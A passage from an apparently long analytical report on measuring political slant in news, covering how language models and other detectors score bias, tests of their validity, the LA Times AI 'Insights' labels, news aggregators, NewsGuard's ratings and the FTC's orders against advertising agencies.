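| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Centrist | Closer to 50 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Similar to Grok's | Slightly more liberal throughout |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Hard to place on the US scale | Closer to 50, but less so than Gemini's |

A model's political reputation is a poor guide to its scores. If Grok's reputed conservatism had shaped its coding, its scores should have moved in one direction, but they spread out in both. Llama's scores did move in one direction, but it's hard to infer Llama's politics from that, because the hostile media effect might lead a conservative coder to rate a programme as more liberal than other coders do.

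All the main findings held with every model. This is strong evidence for the findings that compare a station with itself over time, such as the steady rise at Fox News, because a constant lean in the model would cancel out in the comparison.

The evidence is weaker for the claim that Fox News is further from neutral than MSNBC, because that depends on where neutral is. Between 2017 and 2020, Fox News averaged 74.9 and MSNBC 34.3, which put them 24.9 and 15.7 points from 50. If a truly neutral segment would have scored 54.6, the two stations would have been equally far from neutral. A coder with liberal views might well make an error of that size by treating slightly liberal news as neutral. The broadcast networks scored about 50, but that supports using 50 as the neutral point only for someone who already considers those networks neutral.

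### When agreement reflects shared errors

Researchers often have several models label the same text and take a majority vote. As with human coders, this helps only if the models make different mistakes.

Horych and colleagues' published scores imply that the three models labeled roughly 79, 80 and 81 percent of BABE's test sentences correctly. If the models had made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would have been right about 89 percent of the time. It was right about 82 percent of the time, barely better than the best single model, so the three must often have been wrong about the same sentences.

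Kennedy and colleagues found something similar in newer models. Apart from DeepSeek, the commercial models largely agreed with one another but agreed only weakly with the dataset's labels. Someone who saw only the models' answers could easily have taken their agreement as a sign of accuracy.

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they can pick up the same associations between words and parties and make the same errors. Some of these apparent errors may instead be mistakes in the reference labels, which are noisy enough to limit any coder's score. Either way, a second or third model adds much less information than might be expected from a separate answer.

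Human coders can share a model's errors too. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their research assistants might have the same liberal bias that some studies attribute to GPT models. If so, the correlation of 0.92 would partly reflect that shared bias. A better check would be to recruit coders from both parties and compare the model's scores with each group's. If its scores for articles like the budget report were consistently closer to the Democrats' than to the Republicans', the researchers would know which way it leaned and roughly how much.

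## Testing whether a detector measures slant

A detector that matches its reference labels 90 percent of the time may still not measure slant, because the labels may not capture it. Suppose most of the "right" articles in a test set come from outlets that cover a lot of crime. A detector could then score well by recognising crime stories instead of slant, and the accuracy figure would look the same.

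Social scientists deal with this problem by predicting how scores would behave if they measured the construct, then checking whether the scores behave that way. The political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier proposed a shared standard for such checks in 2001, and Jacobs and Wallach later brought similar checks to computer science. Scores should agree with other measures of the same construct (convergent validity) and shouldn't simply follow something else, such as topic (discriminant validity).

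In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that computer scientists often skip these checks. The paper focuses on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar texts getting similar numbers. Researchers often calculate the distance between two embeddings and name it after whatever they want to study, such as novelty or bias.

To see the problem, suppose an embedding had one part, *c*, for slant and another, *z*, for everything else. The squared distance between two texts would be

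(*c*₁ − *c*₂)² + (*z*₁ − *z*₂)²

If two budget reports differed by 1 in slant and by 3 in everything else, the squared distance between them would be 10, and only a tenth of that would come from slant. Real embeddings also mix the two parts together. Li, Yu and colleagues adapt a proof that, under common assumptions, many different mixtures of *c* and *z* explain the same texts equally well, so text alone isn't enough to identify which direction is slant. Human labels can help, but a detector trained on them also learns anything else that correlates with the labels.

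Li, Yu and colleagues also reviewed 17 influential papers that measure social constructs. Eleven fully tested reliability, but only one fully showed agreement with an independent measure, and none fully ruled out alternative explanations such as topic or style. Of the four papers on political bias or ideology in news, only one reported coder agreement corrected for chance. The review also gives no agreement figure for its own judgements.

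### Six tests

The table adapts the tests to political slant.

| Test | Example | A result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the construct | Add the missing official estimate to the budget report | The score stays the same, although the makers say the detector measures omission |
| Agreement with independent measures | Compare scores with ratings from people who haven't seen them | The correlation is far below what noise in the ratings would explain |
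| Separation from topic, tone and outlet | Score neutral reports of good and bad economic news | Bad news scores as left-leaning whichever party is in power |
| Response to edits that reverse the favoured party | Swap the parties in a hostile report about a scandal | The score still favours the same party |
| Stability across years, countries and subjects | Use a detector trained on US news from 2018 on British news from 2026 | It ranks British newspapers no better than chance |
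| Equal error rates for left and right | Count the slanted articles it misses on each side | It misses 10 percent of left-leaning articles and 40 percent of right-leaning ones |

To check whether a detector covers the whole construct, Li, Yu and colleagues suggest listing the construct's aspects and collecting texts that experts consider clear or borderline examples. A detector trained on BABE would probably fail on texts slanted by omission, because BABE's labels concern word choice.

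Agreement between two measures is convincing only if they are independent. In *Media Bias Detector* (2025), an early account of the system that Haider and colleagues built, people checked the model's answers instead of labelling articles from scratch, so the answers could have influenced their judgments.

To measure stability, Li, Yu and colleagues recommend a form of the intraclass correlation that, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when every score shifts by the same amount. Using a detector on another country's news could cause such a shift. Britain's main parties both support a publicly funded health service, so a detector trained on American politics might place both on the left whenever health care comes up.

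### Separating slant from topic and tone

This test is difficult to design because topic and tone can be part of slant, as when a newspaper dwells on one party's scandals. Researchers have to decide which influences on a detector's output are legitimate before they can test for the others.

In a worked example in *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues scored online comments for gratitude and found that topic could account for 78 percent of the variation in the scores, compared with 2 percent for length and style. But their topic variable summarises the words in each comment, and people usually express gratitude by writing "thanks", so the variable probably included much of the gratitude it was supposed to exclude. A good slant detector could fail the same test if the topic variable included phrases like "death tax".

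In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, Chatterjee (2026) tested how much an article's tone towards a subject affects its political label. The language model Llama 3.3 rated the tone of 9,830 articles towards each subject they covered. Chatterjee then compared AllSides' labels with those from three models, coding left as 0, centre as 1 and right as 2. The table shows how much further right the labels were when the tone towards Donald Trump was fairly positive (75th percentile) than when it was fairly negative (25th percentile).

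| Source of the label | Shift to the right | F1 against AllSides' labels |
|---|---|---|
| AllSides | 0.135 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini, after extra training for the task | 0.158 | 72 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.255 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.316 | 55 |

Llama matched AllSides' labels slightly more often than the untrained GPT-4o-mini did, but tone affected Llama's labels more. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference. Chatterjee concludes that on partisan topics, model labels may be reliable for the direction of such effects but not for their size.

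The comparison with people is less certain. The 95 percent confidence interval for AllSides runs from about 0 to 0.27, which includes GPT-4o-mini's result. Llama also rated the tone, so if it misread an article, the mistake could affect both the tone rating and the label and make the link between them look stronger. The articles come from an expanded version of Baly and colleagues' dataset, where many labels probably describe the outlet rather than the article. Such labels would depend only weakly on the tone of a single article, so the models might look oversensitive even if they judged the articles well.

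### Reversing the favoured party

Edits are useful because researchers can predict how the score should change without knowing the article's true slant. Suppose a hostile report about a Republican governor's fundraising scandal scores *s*, and the same report with the parties swapped scores *s*′. If the detector responds only to which party the text favours, *s*′ should equal −*s*. When it doesn't, researchers can split the original score into two parts:

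*s* = (*s* − *s*′) / 2 + (*s* + *s*′) / 2

Only the first part changes sign when the favoured party changes. If the original scores −2, where negative means Democratic, and the swapped version scores +0.5, the first part is −1.25 and the second is −0.75. The detector therefore places both versions 0.75 points too far towards the Democrats, perhaps because of the topic or a badly chosen zero.

Swapping names doesn't work for every article, because a detector might reasonably treat a Democratic plan to cut the top tax rate differently from a Republican one. Invented scandals and procedural disputes suit this test better. For the budget report, an editor could keep the parties the same, quote only opponents and change "long-overdue relief" to "reckless giveaway". The score should then move towards the Democrats. No published study seems to have tested a news slant detector this way.

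Li, Yu and colleagues propose a related way to improve scores. A language model writes a neutral version of each text, and researchers subtract that version's score from the original's. This resembles Mullainathan and Shleifer's formula, with the language model supplying the unslanted report *d*. The subtraction should remove much of the effect of topic, but it defines zero slant as whatever the model writes as neutral.

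### Unequal errors behind a good score

Overall accuracy can be high even when a detector fails on one side of the political spectrum. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) uses a set of 4,434 expert-rated articles, of which 2,659 are neutral, 1,148 left-leaning and 627 right-leaning. A detector that labeled all the neutral and left-leaning articles correctly but called every right-leaning article neutral would have an accuracy of 3,807 / 4,434, or 86 percent.

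Averaging the accuracy figures for the three groups gives 67 percent, which is a clearer warning, but publishing all three figures is better still. Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of articles. If researchers cut the neutral articles to 1,148, as that study did for its validation set, the same detector's overall accuracy falls to 79 percent.

Equal error rates don't prove that a detector is fair, because researchers calculate them from the reference labels. If coders often miss subtle right-leaning slant, as *BiasLab* suspected, a detector trained on their labels can miss it too and still appear to treat both sides equally.

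### Journalists who change employer

*Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx, October 2026) shows what thorough checking can achieve and where it falls short. The paper examines how much individual journalists influence slant. To score about 9 million newspaper articles, it uses politicians' behaviour as a source of labels.

1. They collected tweets from more than 1,800 accounts linked to American politicians and downloaded a sample of the articles that the tweets linked to.
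2. They used language models to remove pages that weren't news and tweets that criticised the article. This left 182,538 shared articles, including repeats, of which 70 percent came from Democrats.
3. They gave the two parties equal weight within each month and trained RoBERTa, an older language model based on BERT, to predict the sharer's party from roughly the first 500 words.
4. They applied the trained model to articles that 279 newspapers published between 2013 and 2018. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher means more conservative.

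The model identified which party's politicians had shared an unseen article 82 percent of the time, averaged over the two parties. In a separate test, accuracy was 83.1 percent with a random split of articles and 76.9 percent with whole outlets held out, so the model had learned more than how to recognise outlets. But these results only show that it can predict which party's politicians share an article, and politicians might share articles for reasons other than slant. For example, a Democrat from Detroit might share a neutral story about Detroit.

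The words that most influenced the model suggest that this matters. "Trump" tops the list of words that pushed scores towards the Democrats, which also includes "Detroit". The Republican list includes "Texas", "Fox" and even "said". Boxell and colleagues found that several national newspapers, including *The Wall Street Journal*, moved left after the 2016 election. Part of that shift may be an error, since any newspaper would mention Trump more once he had won. Their analysis of journalists who changed employer subtracts each month's average score, which removes any shift that all newspapers share.

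Boxell and colleagues checked their model against human judgement using 5,673 of the articles from Budak and colleagues' study, which coders had rated without seeing the outlet's name. The rank correlation between the model's scores and the coders' ratings was 0.31. The ordinary correlation was 0.29, compared with 0.12 for a newer version of the phrase method trained on the same shared articles. When they replaced names, places, organisations and dates in the training articles with generic terms, the rank correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.22. The model's agreement with the coders therefore depends partly on these details, which may be real evidence of slant or a shortcut.

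### How much of the gap is coder noise?

A correlation of 0.29 looks poor, but the human ratings are noisy, and no detector can predict random errors. The usual correction, which goes back to work by the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904, is the attenuation formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in a set of scores that isn't random error. Random error lowers the correlation between two sets of scores because it adds variation that the sets don't share.

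Suppose the detector's scores have a reliability of 0.95 and the human ratings have a reliability of 0.56, which matches the agreement on political bias in the 2026 experiment with 24 definitions. The highest correlation we could then expect between them is the square root of 0.56 × 0.95, or about 0.73, even if the detector had no error other than random noise. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.60 by 0.73 would give an estimated true correlation of about 0.82.

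The formula also gives a rough estimate of the true correlation for Boxell and colleagues' model. Budak and colleagues had two coders rate each article, and one coder's ratings explain 15.1 percent of the variation in the other's. This equals a correlation of 0.39, which can serve as an estimate of a single coder's reliability. The model always gives the same text the same score, so its reliability is 1. A perfect detector would reach a correlation of √0.39, or 0.62. Dividing the model's observed correlation of 0.29 by 0.62 gives a true correlation of about 0.47.

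The observed correlation is 0.29, which is 0.71 below a perfect correlation of 1. Coder noise accounts for 0.38 of that gap, slightly more than half, and the model accounts for the other 0.33. With noise-free ratings, the model's correlation would still be only moderate, at 0.67.

This estimate depends on assumptions that may not hold. One of the two coders saw the outlet's name, and two coders who hadn't seen it might have agreed more. In that case, noise would explain less of the gap and the model would look worse. The formula also assumes that the coders' errors are unrelated to the model's. If the coders and the model both treat any mention of Trump as a sign of slant, the corrected correlation is too high. Averaging more ratings would reduce the need for a correction. With five similar coders per article, a perfect detector could reach a correlation of about 0.87 with their average rating.

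### What the moves can show

Journalists who changed newspapers provide another check on the scores. Their scores moved by 77 percent of the gap between the two newspapers' average scores, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 64 to 90 percent. This suggests that the scores reflect both the newspaper and the writer, because they would have moved by the whole gap if the model detected only house style, and not at all if it detected only personal style.

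Topic doesn't seem to explain the shift. When Boxell and colleagues replaced each article's score with the average for its topic, the shift almost disappeared, so it didn't come mainly from journalists moving to topics with different average scores. Differences between topics accounted for only 9 percent of the variation in scores. But there were just 17 topics, and "politics and government" is so broad that a move from city politics to Congress wouldn't show up.

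The part of a journalist's score that stays the same after a move could reflect their political views, but Boxell and colleagues acknowledge that it could also reflect their sources, expertise or writing style. Articles by registered Republicans averaged 0.56 and those by registered Democrats 0.45, a difference in the expected direction. Much of that difference probably comes from where the journalists work, since the Republicans' newspapers also had higher average scores.

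The model is much better suited to comparing large groups of articles than to labelling a single article, although averaging won't remove errors linked to an outlet's location or subject matter.

### How HierBias reports success

Recent papers on detecting biased sentences usually report a much narrower set of results. *HierBias* (Li, Yan and Dong, 2026) presents a detector that first represents each sentence separately, then uses a second network to take the surrounding sentences into account. The detector predicts whether a sentence is biased and, if so, which of four types of bias it contains.

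On BABE, HierBias has an F1 score of 0.853 and a Matthews coefficient of 0.723. The best earlier detector in the comparison has 0.831 and 0.693. The difference is statistically significant, but the test used only a tenth of BABE's 3,700 sentences, so an improvement of two percentage points amounts to about eight sentences. Without the network that reads the surrounding sentences, HierBias's F1 falls to 0.831, which Li, Yan and Dong take as evidence that context helps.

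Context may well help, but BABE is an odd dataset for showing this, since biased word choice rarely depends on the surrounding sentences. *MBIC*, which supplied nearly half of BABE's sentences, took fewer than two per article on average, so many have no labelled neighbours. Li, Yan and Dong don't explain where they got the surrounding text.

They also tested HierBias on BASIL without training it on that dataset, and report a Matthews coefficient of 0.641. In their comparison, an ordinary RoBERTa model trained on BABE scored 0.548. Horych and colleagues' classifier, trained on BABE's expert labels, scored only 0.17 on BASIL. A gap this large probably means the two teams prepared or scored BASIL differently, so the result needs an explanation before anyone cites it as evidence that HierBias works on new data.

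HierBias comes closest to any of the six tests with its BASIL result. Li, Yan and Dong don't report the labels' reliability, so readers can't tell how high a perfect detector would score. They also don't hold out whole outlets or subjects, or check whether scores follow topic or tone. They compare how the network processes one Fox News article and one Reuters article, but comparing two articles can't separate bias from other differences between the outlets.

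HierBias doesn't predict which side a sentence favours, so it can't measure political slant by itself, and swapping the parties in a sentence shouldn't change its output. This would be easy to test. Another test would be to compare how often it wrongly flags neutral sentences from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, since a detector that doesn't label sentences as left or right can still make more mistakes on one side's sentences.

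## Using bias scores in newsrooms, advertising and moderation

Whether a bias score is good enough depends on its use. Boxell and colleagues' model can compare thousands of articles from two newspapers, but its score for any one of those articles is too noisy to print beside the headline.

| Decision | What the score has to get right | Who suffers from an error |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a reader how an article leans | That article, on a scale the reader understands | The reader and the writer |
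| Auditing a newsroom | The average and spread over many articles | The newsroom, which may fix the wrong thing |
| Directing advertising money | The site or page where the advertisement will appear | A publisher that loses income |
| Demoting a post | Each post, with few false alarms for either party | The person who wrote the post |

### Political labels at the *Los Angeles Times*

In March 2025 the *Los Angeles Times* began putting AI-generated political labels on its opinion pieces. Readers who press an "Insights" button see where the piece falls on a five-step scale from left to right, along with a summary and a list of other views on the subject. According to The Decoder's *LA Times AI tool lasts just one day before generating sympathetic view*, the labels come from a partnership with Particle.News, a startup founded by former Twitter engineers, and no journalist reviews the AI's output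 before it appears.

The paper's owner, the biotechnology billionaire Patrick Soon-Shiong, wanted its liberal opinion pages to reflect more points of view. He announced the feature on X with the words "no more echo chamber". According to Deseret News, he had already blocked an endorsement of Kamala Harris in 2024 and said he was looking for more conservative or moderate columnists. His critics accused him of trying to please Donald Trump.

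The feature caused a scandal almost at once, over its list of other views rather than its labels. Columnist Gustavo Arellano had written that Anaheim should remember the Ku Klux Klan's part in its history. Insights added a note that local accounts sometimes presented the Klan of the 1920s as a product of "white Protestant culture" rather than a hate movement, "minimizing its ideological threat". Many people took this as a defence of the Klan, and some cancelled their subscriptions. The paper removed Insights from the column but kept it on others.

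Arellano thought people had misread the tool's note on his column. According to Michael Davis's commentary for the University of Technology Sydney (2025), Arellano took the note to be describing how local accounts had played down the Klan, which was the point of the column. His reading seems better, because "minimizing" makes most sense as a criticism of those accounts. But the note appeared under the heading "Different Views on the Topic", which encourages readers to take it as a reply to Arellano. He also said that the tool's other two notes on the column were "wildly out of context", but those errors got much less attention.

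None of this shows whether the political labels were accurate, because a system can summarise opposing views badly and still label columns correctly, or summarise them well and label columns wrongly.

The main evidence about the labels comes from AllSides, which looked at 33 of the labelled articles and rated more than a third of them further left than the *Times* had. It concluded that the labels were biased to the left, meaning that they moved left-leaning articles towards the centre and made the paper look more balanced than it is.

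That may be right, but the figure is weak support for it. More than a third of 33 is at least 12 articles. AllSides doesn't say how many it rated further *right* than the *Times* had, and if that number was also 12, the labels were noisy but didn't favour a side. It also doesn't say how it chose the articles, how large the differences were, or whether its raters knew they were reading the *Times*, which AllSides already rated Lean Left.

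AllSides also has an interest in the outcome. It sells its own bias-checking tool, and it discloses that it worked with the *Times* from November 2024 to February 2025, sharing access to its data and advising the paper on how to rate single articles with AI. Insights doesn't use AllSides' technology. The 33 ratings are best read as criticism from a knowledgeable competitor.

Even accurate labels might not be much use on opinion pieces, because columns openly take a position and most people can work out what it is by reading them. Mariel Garza, who used to run the paper's editorials, called the idea of a "bias meter" an insult to readers' intelligence. Davis tried the tool on another column, learned that it "generally aligns with a Center Left point of view", and wondered what readers were supposed to do with this information. The label might make centre-left readers feel welcome, but it could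 drive the rest away.

AllSides argues that the newspaper should have rated its news reports, where balance matters more. Labels on news would certainly give readers more information, but they are harder to get right because so much of the slant in news lies in what a reporter left out. Mistakes also do more harm, since a wrong label on a news report implies that the reporter did the job badly, while one on a column misstates the writer's opinion.

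The paper's union objected to publishing analysis that no editor had checked, and said the money would have been better spent on reporting. Insights was in use in April 2025, according to Deseret News, but it isn't clear whether it still is.

### Labels in news aggregators

Other services put political labels on news from many outlets. *Bias Busters* (2025), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes several of them. AllSides gathers articles on the same story from the left, centre and right. Ground News and Tangle also label or analyse articles by their politics, and Freespoke sorts search results the same way. Their potential audience is large, since 77 percent of American adults told the Pew Research Center in 2024 that news organisations tend to favour one side.

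An aggregator that labels an article with its outlet's rating will often mislabel it. Suppose a reader picks one article at random from *The New York Times* and one from Fox News, hoping to see both sides. In Braghieri and colleagues' data, no more than half of either outlet's articles leaned the expected way, so the chance that both do is at most 25 percent. That chance is probably higher for two reports on the same political dispute, which a good aggregator offers. Even then, the reader may get two neutral reports and think they have compared left with right.

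A single left-right label also doesn't show which issue the slant concerns. AllSides' editor, Henry Brechter, told CJR that its system is "too confined to the left/right binary". The company is building a tool called AllStances that would use AI to set out perhaps ten positions on a subject. This could help with newspapers that are left of their readers on gay rights and right of them on the minimum wage. Someone would have to decide which positions to include, and Brechter admits that the team hasn't settled on a cutoff.

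In *Visual Indicators*, seeing an outlet's political rating didn't reliably help people find biased words later. But the experiment didn't test whether ratings lead people to read more widely and judge the news more fairly, which is what aggregators mostly promise.

A direct test would randomly show an aggregator's users the correct label, no label or a wrong one, then record which articles they open and how fair they think they are. The researchers would have to tell the users about the wrong labels afterwards. If a wrong label changed people's judgments as much as a correct one, they would be judging the label rather than the article. The hostile media effect gives some reason to worry about this, since partisans are quick to see bias even without a label.

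### Auditing a newsroom

Some news organisations pay to have their own work rated. AllSides sells audits that score a newsroom's output and report how different parts of its audience react to it. Its Bias Checker, which the company compares to the grammar tool Grammarly, can also run inside journalists' writing software and flag possible bias before publication. Newsrooms that pass an audit can get a trademarked "Balance Certification".

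Bias scores suit audits in one respect, because an audit can pool hundreds of articles. An audit is most reliable when it compares a newsroom with its own past, since any constant lean in the scores cancels out, provided that nobody has changed the model or the instructions in between. Certifying a newsroom as balanced is harder to justify, because the result depends on which score the method treats as neutral.

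The Bias Checker creates a further problem if the auditor measures success with a similar score. An editor who runs the invented budget report through such a tool might change "long-overdue relief" to "the tax cut" and move the score to the centre, but the report would still omit the official estimate of who gains. If the whole newsroom edits this way for a year, its scores will improve even if its reporting doesn't. An auditor can guard against this by using raters who have never seen the tool's output and by checking a sample of stories against other outlets' reports for missing facts.

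AllSides says that its clients *Newsweek*, Spectrum News and Straight Arrow News all earned Center or balanced ratings, and that their audiences grew as a result. It doesn't compare them with similar outlets that didn't hire it, so the growth could have other causes. AllSides also has an obvious conflict of interest, because it rates the outlets that pay it. At least one case suggests that payment doesn't buy a good rating. CJR lists the Associated Press as a client, and AllSides' own blind surveys put the AP left of centre.

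### Does NewsGuard rate politics?

Advertisers want ratings of news sites for a more practical reason. Software places most online advertisements, and an average campaign runs on 44,000 websites, too many for the company's staff to check. Many advertisers therefore use outside lists to avoid sites that might embarrass them, a practice the industry calls brand safety.

NewsGuard, which two veteran journalists founded in 2018, sells such ratings. The company says in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that it measures journalistic practice, not politics. Its analysts score each site out of 100 on nine weighted criteria, such as whether it repeatedly publishes false information, corrects its errors and discloses who owns it. NewsGuard publishes the criteria, lets the site respond, and prints its reasons with the score.

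Critics say the ratings are political anyway. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has accused NewsGuard of seeming to give major left-leaning outlets "a free pass". Newsmax, a low-rated conservative broadcaster, has campaigned against the company for years. Consortium News, a low-rated left-leaning site, sued it for defamation and lost. Even neutral observers blur the distinction. CJR's article, for example, describes NewsGuard as a company that rates outlets "on bias".

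NewsGuard replies that it scores Fox News above MSNBC, the conservative Washington Examiner above the liberal Daily Beast, and the conservative Daily Caller above the liberal Daily Kos. These pairs show that NewsGuard doesn't always rate left-leaning outlets higher, but they can't rule out a smaller bias, because NewsGuard chose the pairs and a site can outscore a rival and still lose a few points unfairly. Complaints from both sides don't prove that NewsGuard is neutral either.

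A lower average score for conservative sites wouldn't prove that NewsGuard is biased against them, because conservative and liberal sites might differ in how often they publish false stories. To test for bias, researchers could remove the branding from samples of each site's work, have analysts from both parties apply the nine criteria separately, and check whether NewsGuard's scores are consistently harsher on one side than the panel's. The criterion on citing multiple sources and differing viewpoints deserves particular attention because it is close to what several definitions in this field call slant.

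A site's score is a limited guide for an advertiser who wants to avoid false stories, because each advertisement appears on a particular page. Park and colleagues found that the credibility of articles matched that of their outlets only about half the time.

### The orders against advertising agencies

The FTC has since restricted how the largest advertising agencies can use ratings like these.

| Date | Agencies | Order |
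|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Omnicom and IPG | As a condition of their merger, a draft order bars them from steering advertising by publishers' political viewpoints |
| September 2025 | Omnicom and IPG | The final order also covers judgments about accuracy or "bias", and journalistic standards that a third party sets |
| April 2026 | WPP, Publicis and Dentsu | Similar orders settle a complaint of collusion |
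| June 2026 | Havas | A similar order covers the last of the "Big Six" agencies |

The FTC bases its case on competition law. It argues that agencies should compete by offering advertisers different brand-safety tools. Its complaint alleges that from 2018 onwards they instead agreed, through their trade associations, on a common minimum standard aimed at "misinformation". A site that fell below this standard risked losing advertising from all of them at once. The FTC says this reduced advertisers' choice and cut off money from disfavoured political views, and that NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index used the "misinformation" category to promote such cuts.

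No court has tested these claims at trial. The agencies settled, and in the FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction* (2026), Havas neither admits nor denies the allegations. The district court approved the settlements with Havas and the three agencies before it.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* on Omnicom bars the company for ten years from using lists or ratings of publishers based on political viewpoint to decide where advertisements go. Its definition of a viewpoint includes describing news as "misinformation" or "bias", so the order treats a bias rating as a political opinion, no matter how careful the measurement was. AllSides and Ad Fontes ratings would presumably fall under this definition, as well as NewsGuard scores.

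Under a large exception, the agency may use such a list if a client expressly tells it to, but it may not offer that client's list to anyone else. Public Knowledge's *The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* argues that this undermines the order's impact, since tens of thousands of advertisers actually decide where their ads run. That is probably true of big brands with their own media staff, but a small company that leaves everything to its agency may never think to ask for a list. The exception also leaves each advertiser to check separately whether a rating is any good, and few of them can run the tests in the previous section.

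### NewsGuard's lawsuit

In May 2025 the FTC also demanded a wide range of NewsGuard's internal documents. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then sued in February 2026. It argues that the government is punishing it for its opinions about news sites, and that this would violate the First Amendment even if the ratings were biased. As evidence it cites Ferguson's attacks on the company before he became chairman, and the change in the Omnicom order after Newsmax complained that the draft didn't reach NewsGuard. NewsGuard's *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026) puts the legal cost of complying at more than 28 percent of the company's revenue from brand-safety services over the same period.

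In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson denies that the FTC retaliated against NewsGuard for its speech. He argues that speech can't have been the reason for the demand, because it was one of 17 and the other recipients hadn't published what NewsGuard published. He also says the Omnicom order doesn't name NewsGuard and applies to any company with a similar service. He agrees that the FTC revised the order after comments from Newsmax and others, but says they had pointed out that the draft might not prevent collusion. He responds to the complaint about legal costs by saying that every investigation imposes them.

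The two sides therefore agree on much of what happened but disagree about why. Courts have disagreed about related claims. In a parallel case, a federal judge blocked the FTC's demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, and the FTC appealed.

The FTC withdrew its demand to NewsGuard in April 2026, saying that the settlements with WPP, Publicis and Dentsu had resolved the issue. NewsGuard kept fighting the Omnicom condition. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to suspend the condition because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm, but left the company free to ask again. NewsGuard appealed, and by early October 2026 a federal appeals panel in Washington had heard the case and questioned the company's lawyer about what harm it had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes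 NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The court doesn't seem to have ruled yet.

NewsGuard may have difficulty showing that the April orders harmed it. Its co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, told MediaPost that it doesn't work with the agencies that signed them. This weakens the suggestion that its ratings drove those agencies' decisions, but it also means that the orders deprived NewsGuard of possible customers rather than existing ones.

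These cases will not show whether the ratings are accurate, because agencies could collude by using accurate ratings, and an advertiser acting alone could lawfully use inaccurate ones.

### Flagging posts on a platform

NewsGuard's scores appear in social media feeds only for subscribers who install a browser extension, which adds an icon beside each link. The platform isn't involved, and the extension doesn't change the order of posts. Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has accused NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel" with large technology companies, but his accusation isn't evidence that a platform has demoted posts because of a slant score.

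Suppose a platform runs a detector over 10,000 political posts, of which 5 percent are strongly slanted. The detector catches 85 percent of the slanted posts and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly slanted | 425 | 75 | 500 |
| Not strongly slanted | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,375 | 8,625 | 10,000 |

Only 425 of the 1,375 flags, or 31 percent, are correct. If the platform demoted every flagged post, more than two-thirds of the people affected would not have broken its rule. On a test set with equal numbers of slanted and ordinary posts, 89 percent of the same detector's flags would be correct. The share is lower on the platform because ordinary posts are 19 times as common as slanted ones there, so even a modest false alarm rate produces many false alarms.

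A platform might want at least 80 percent of its flags to be correct. If the detector still caught 425 slanted posts, it could raise no more than about 106 false alarms, which means wrongly flagging 1.1 percent of ordinary posts instead of 10 percent. The platform can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher score for a flag, but the detector will then miss more slanted posts.

Suppose that Democrats wrote half of the posts and Republicans the other half, and that 5 percent of each half are strongly slanted. The detector wrongly flags 6 percent of the Democrats' ordinary posts and 14 percent of the Republicans'. This could happen if most of the coders who labeled its training data were liberals, or if it reacts to phrases that Republicans use more. Democrats then get 285 false alarms and Republicans get 665. The total is still 950, so every figure in the table stays the same, and someone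 who saw only the overall results could not detect the difference between the parties.

Five percent of each party's posts are slanted. If the detector catches these posts equally well on both sides, it flags 10 percent of Democrats' posts and nearly 18 percent of Republicans'. About 43 percent of its flags on Democrats' posts are correct, compared with 24 percent on Republicans'. A journalist could easily misreport the difference in flag rates as proof that Republicans post more slanted material.

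The same detector could still help choose which posts people review. Reviewers would read 1,375 posts instead of 10,000 and find 85 percent of the slanted ones. The platform would have to recruit reviewers from both parties, and Republicans' posts would still face more scrutiny until someone fixed the detector. The platform would also need a reason to demote slanted posts, since a slanted post can be entirely accurate and taking sides is a normal part of talking about politics.

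### What a publisher of scores should disclose

Publishers of bias scores already disclose some useful information. NewsGuard publishes its criteria and the history of each site's ratings, and AllSides' staff state their own political leanings. But Ad Fontes keeps its weights secret, and readers who see a label like "Center Left" on a newspaper column can't tell from it how it was assigned.

A full disclosure for the invented budget report could fit in a short box beside the article:

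> This news report leans slightly Republican, scoring +0.7 on a scale from −5 to +5. A score of zero would mean that it favours neither party, not that it is fair or complete. Three trained coders, a Democrat, an independent and a Republican, read the text without the outlet's name and scored it −1, 0 and +3. They didn't check for missing facts. Because they disagreed so widely, the true lean could easily be Democratic. The score applies only to this report and isn't meant for rating the outlet or the reporter, or for deciding where to advertise. The outlet doesn't pay us. It can challenge the score, and we publish every correction.

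If a model did the scoring, the box should name the model and its version, link to the exact instructions it was given, and say whether a person checked the result. A rating of a whole outlet should also give the number and dates of the articles it is based on, with separate figures for news and opinion.

The publisher should give error rates separately for left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning articles. Anyone who sells a detector for flagging slanted articles should also state what share of its flags would be correct given how common the buyer expects such articles to be, because a figure from a balanced test set can make a poor tool look excellent.

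Publishers should also pass on warnings from the people who made their data. For example, MUDD's makers advise against using it to train systems that label outlets or journalists. A company that does so anyway should disclose that advice to the journalists it labels, as well as to its customers.
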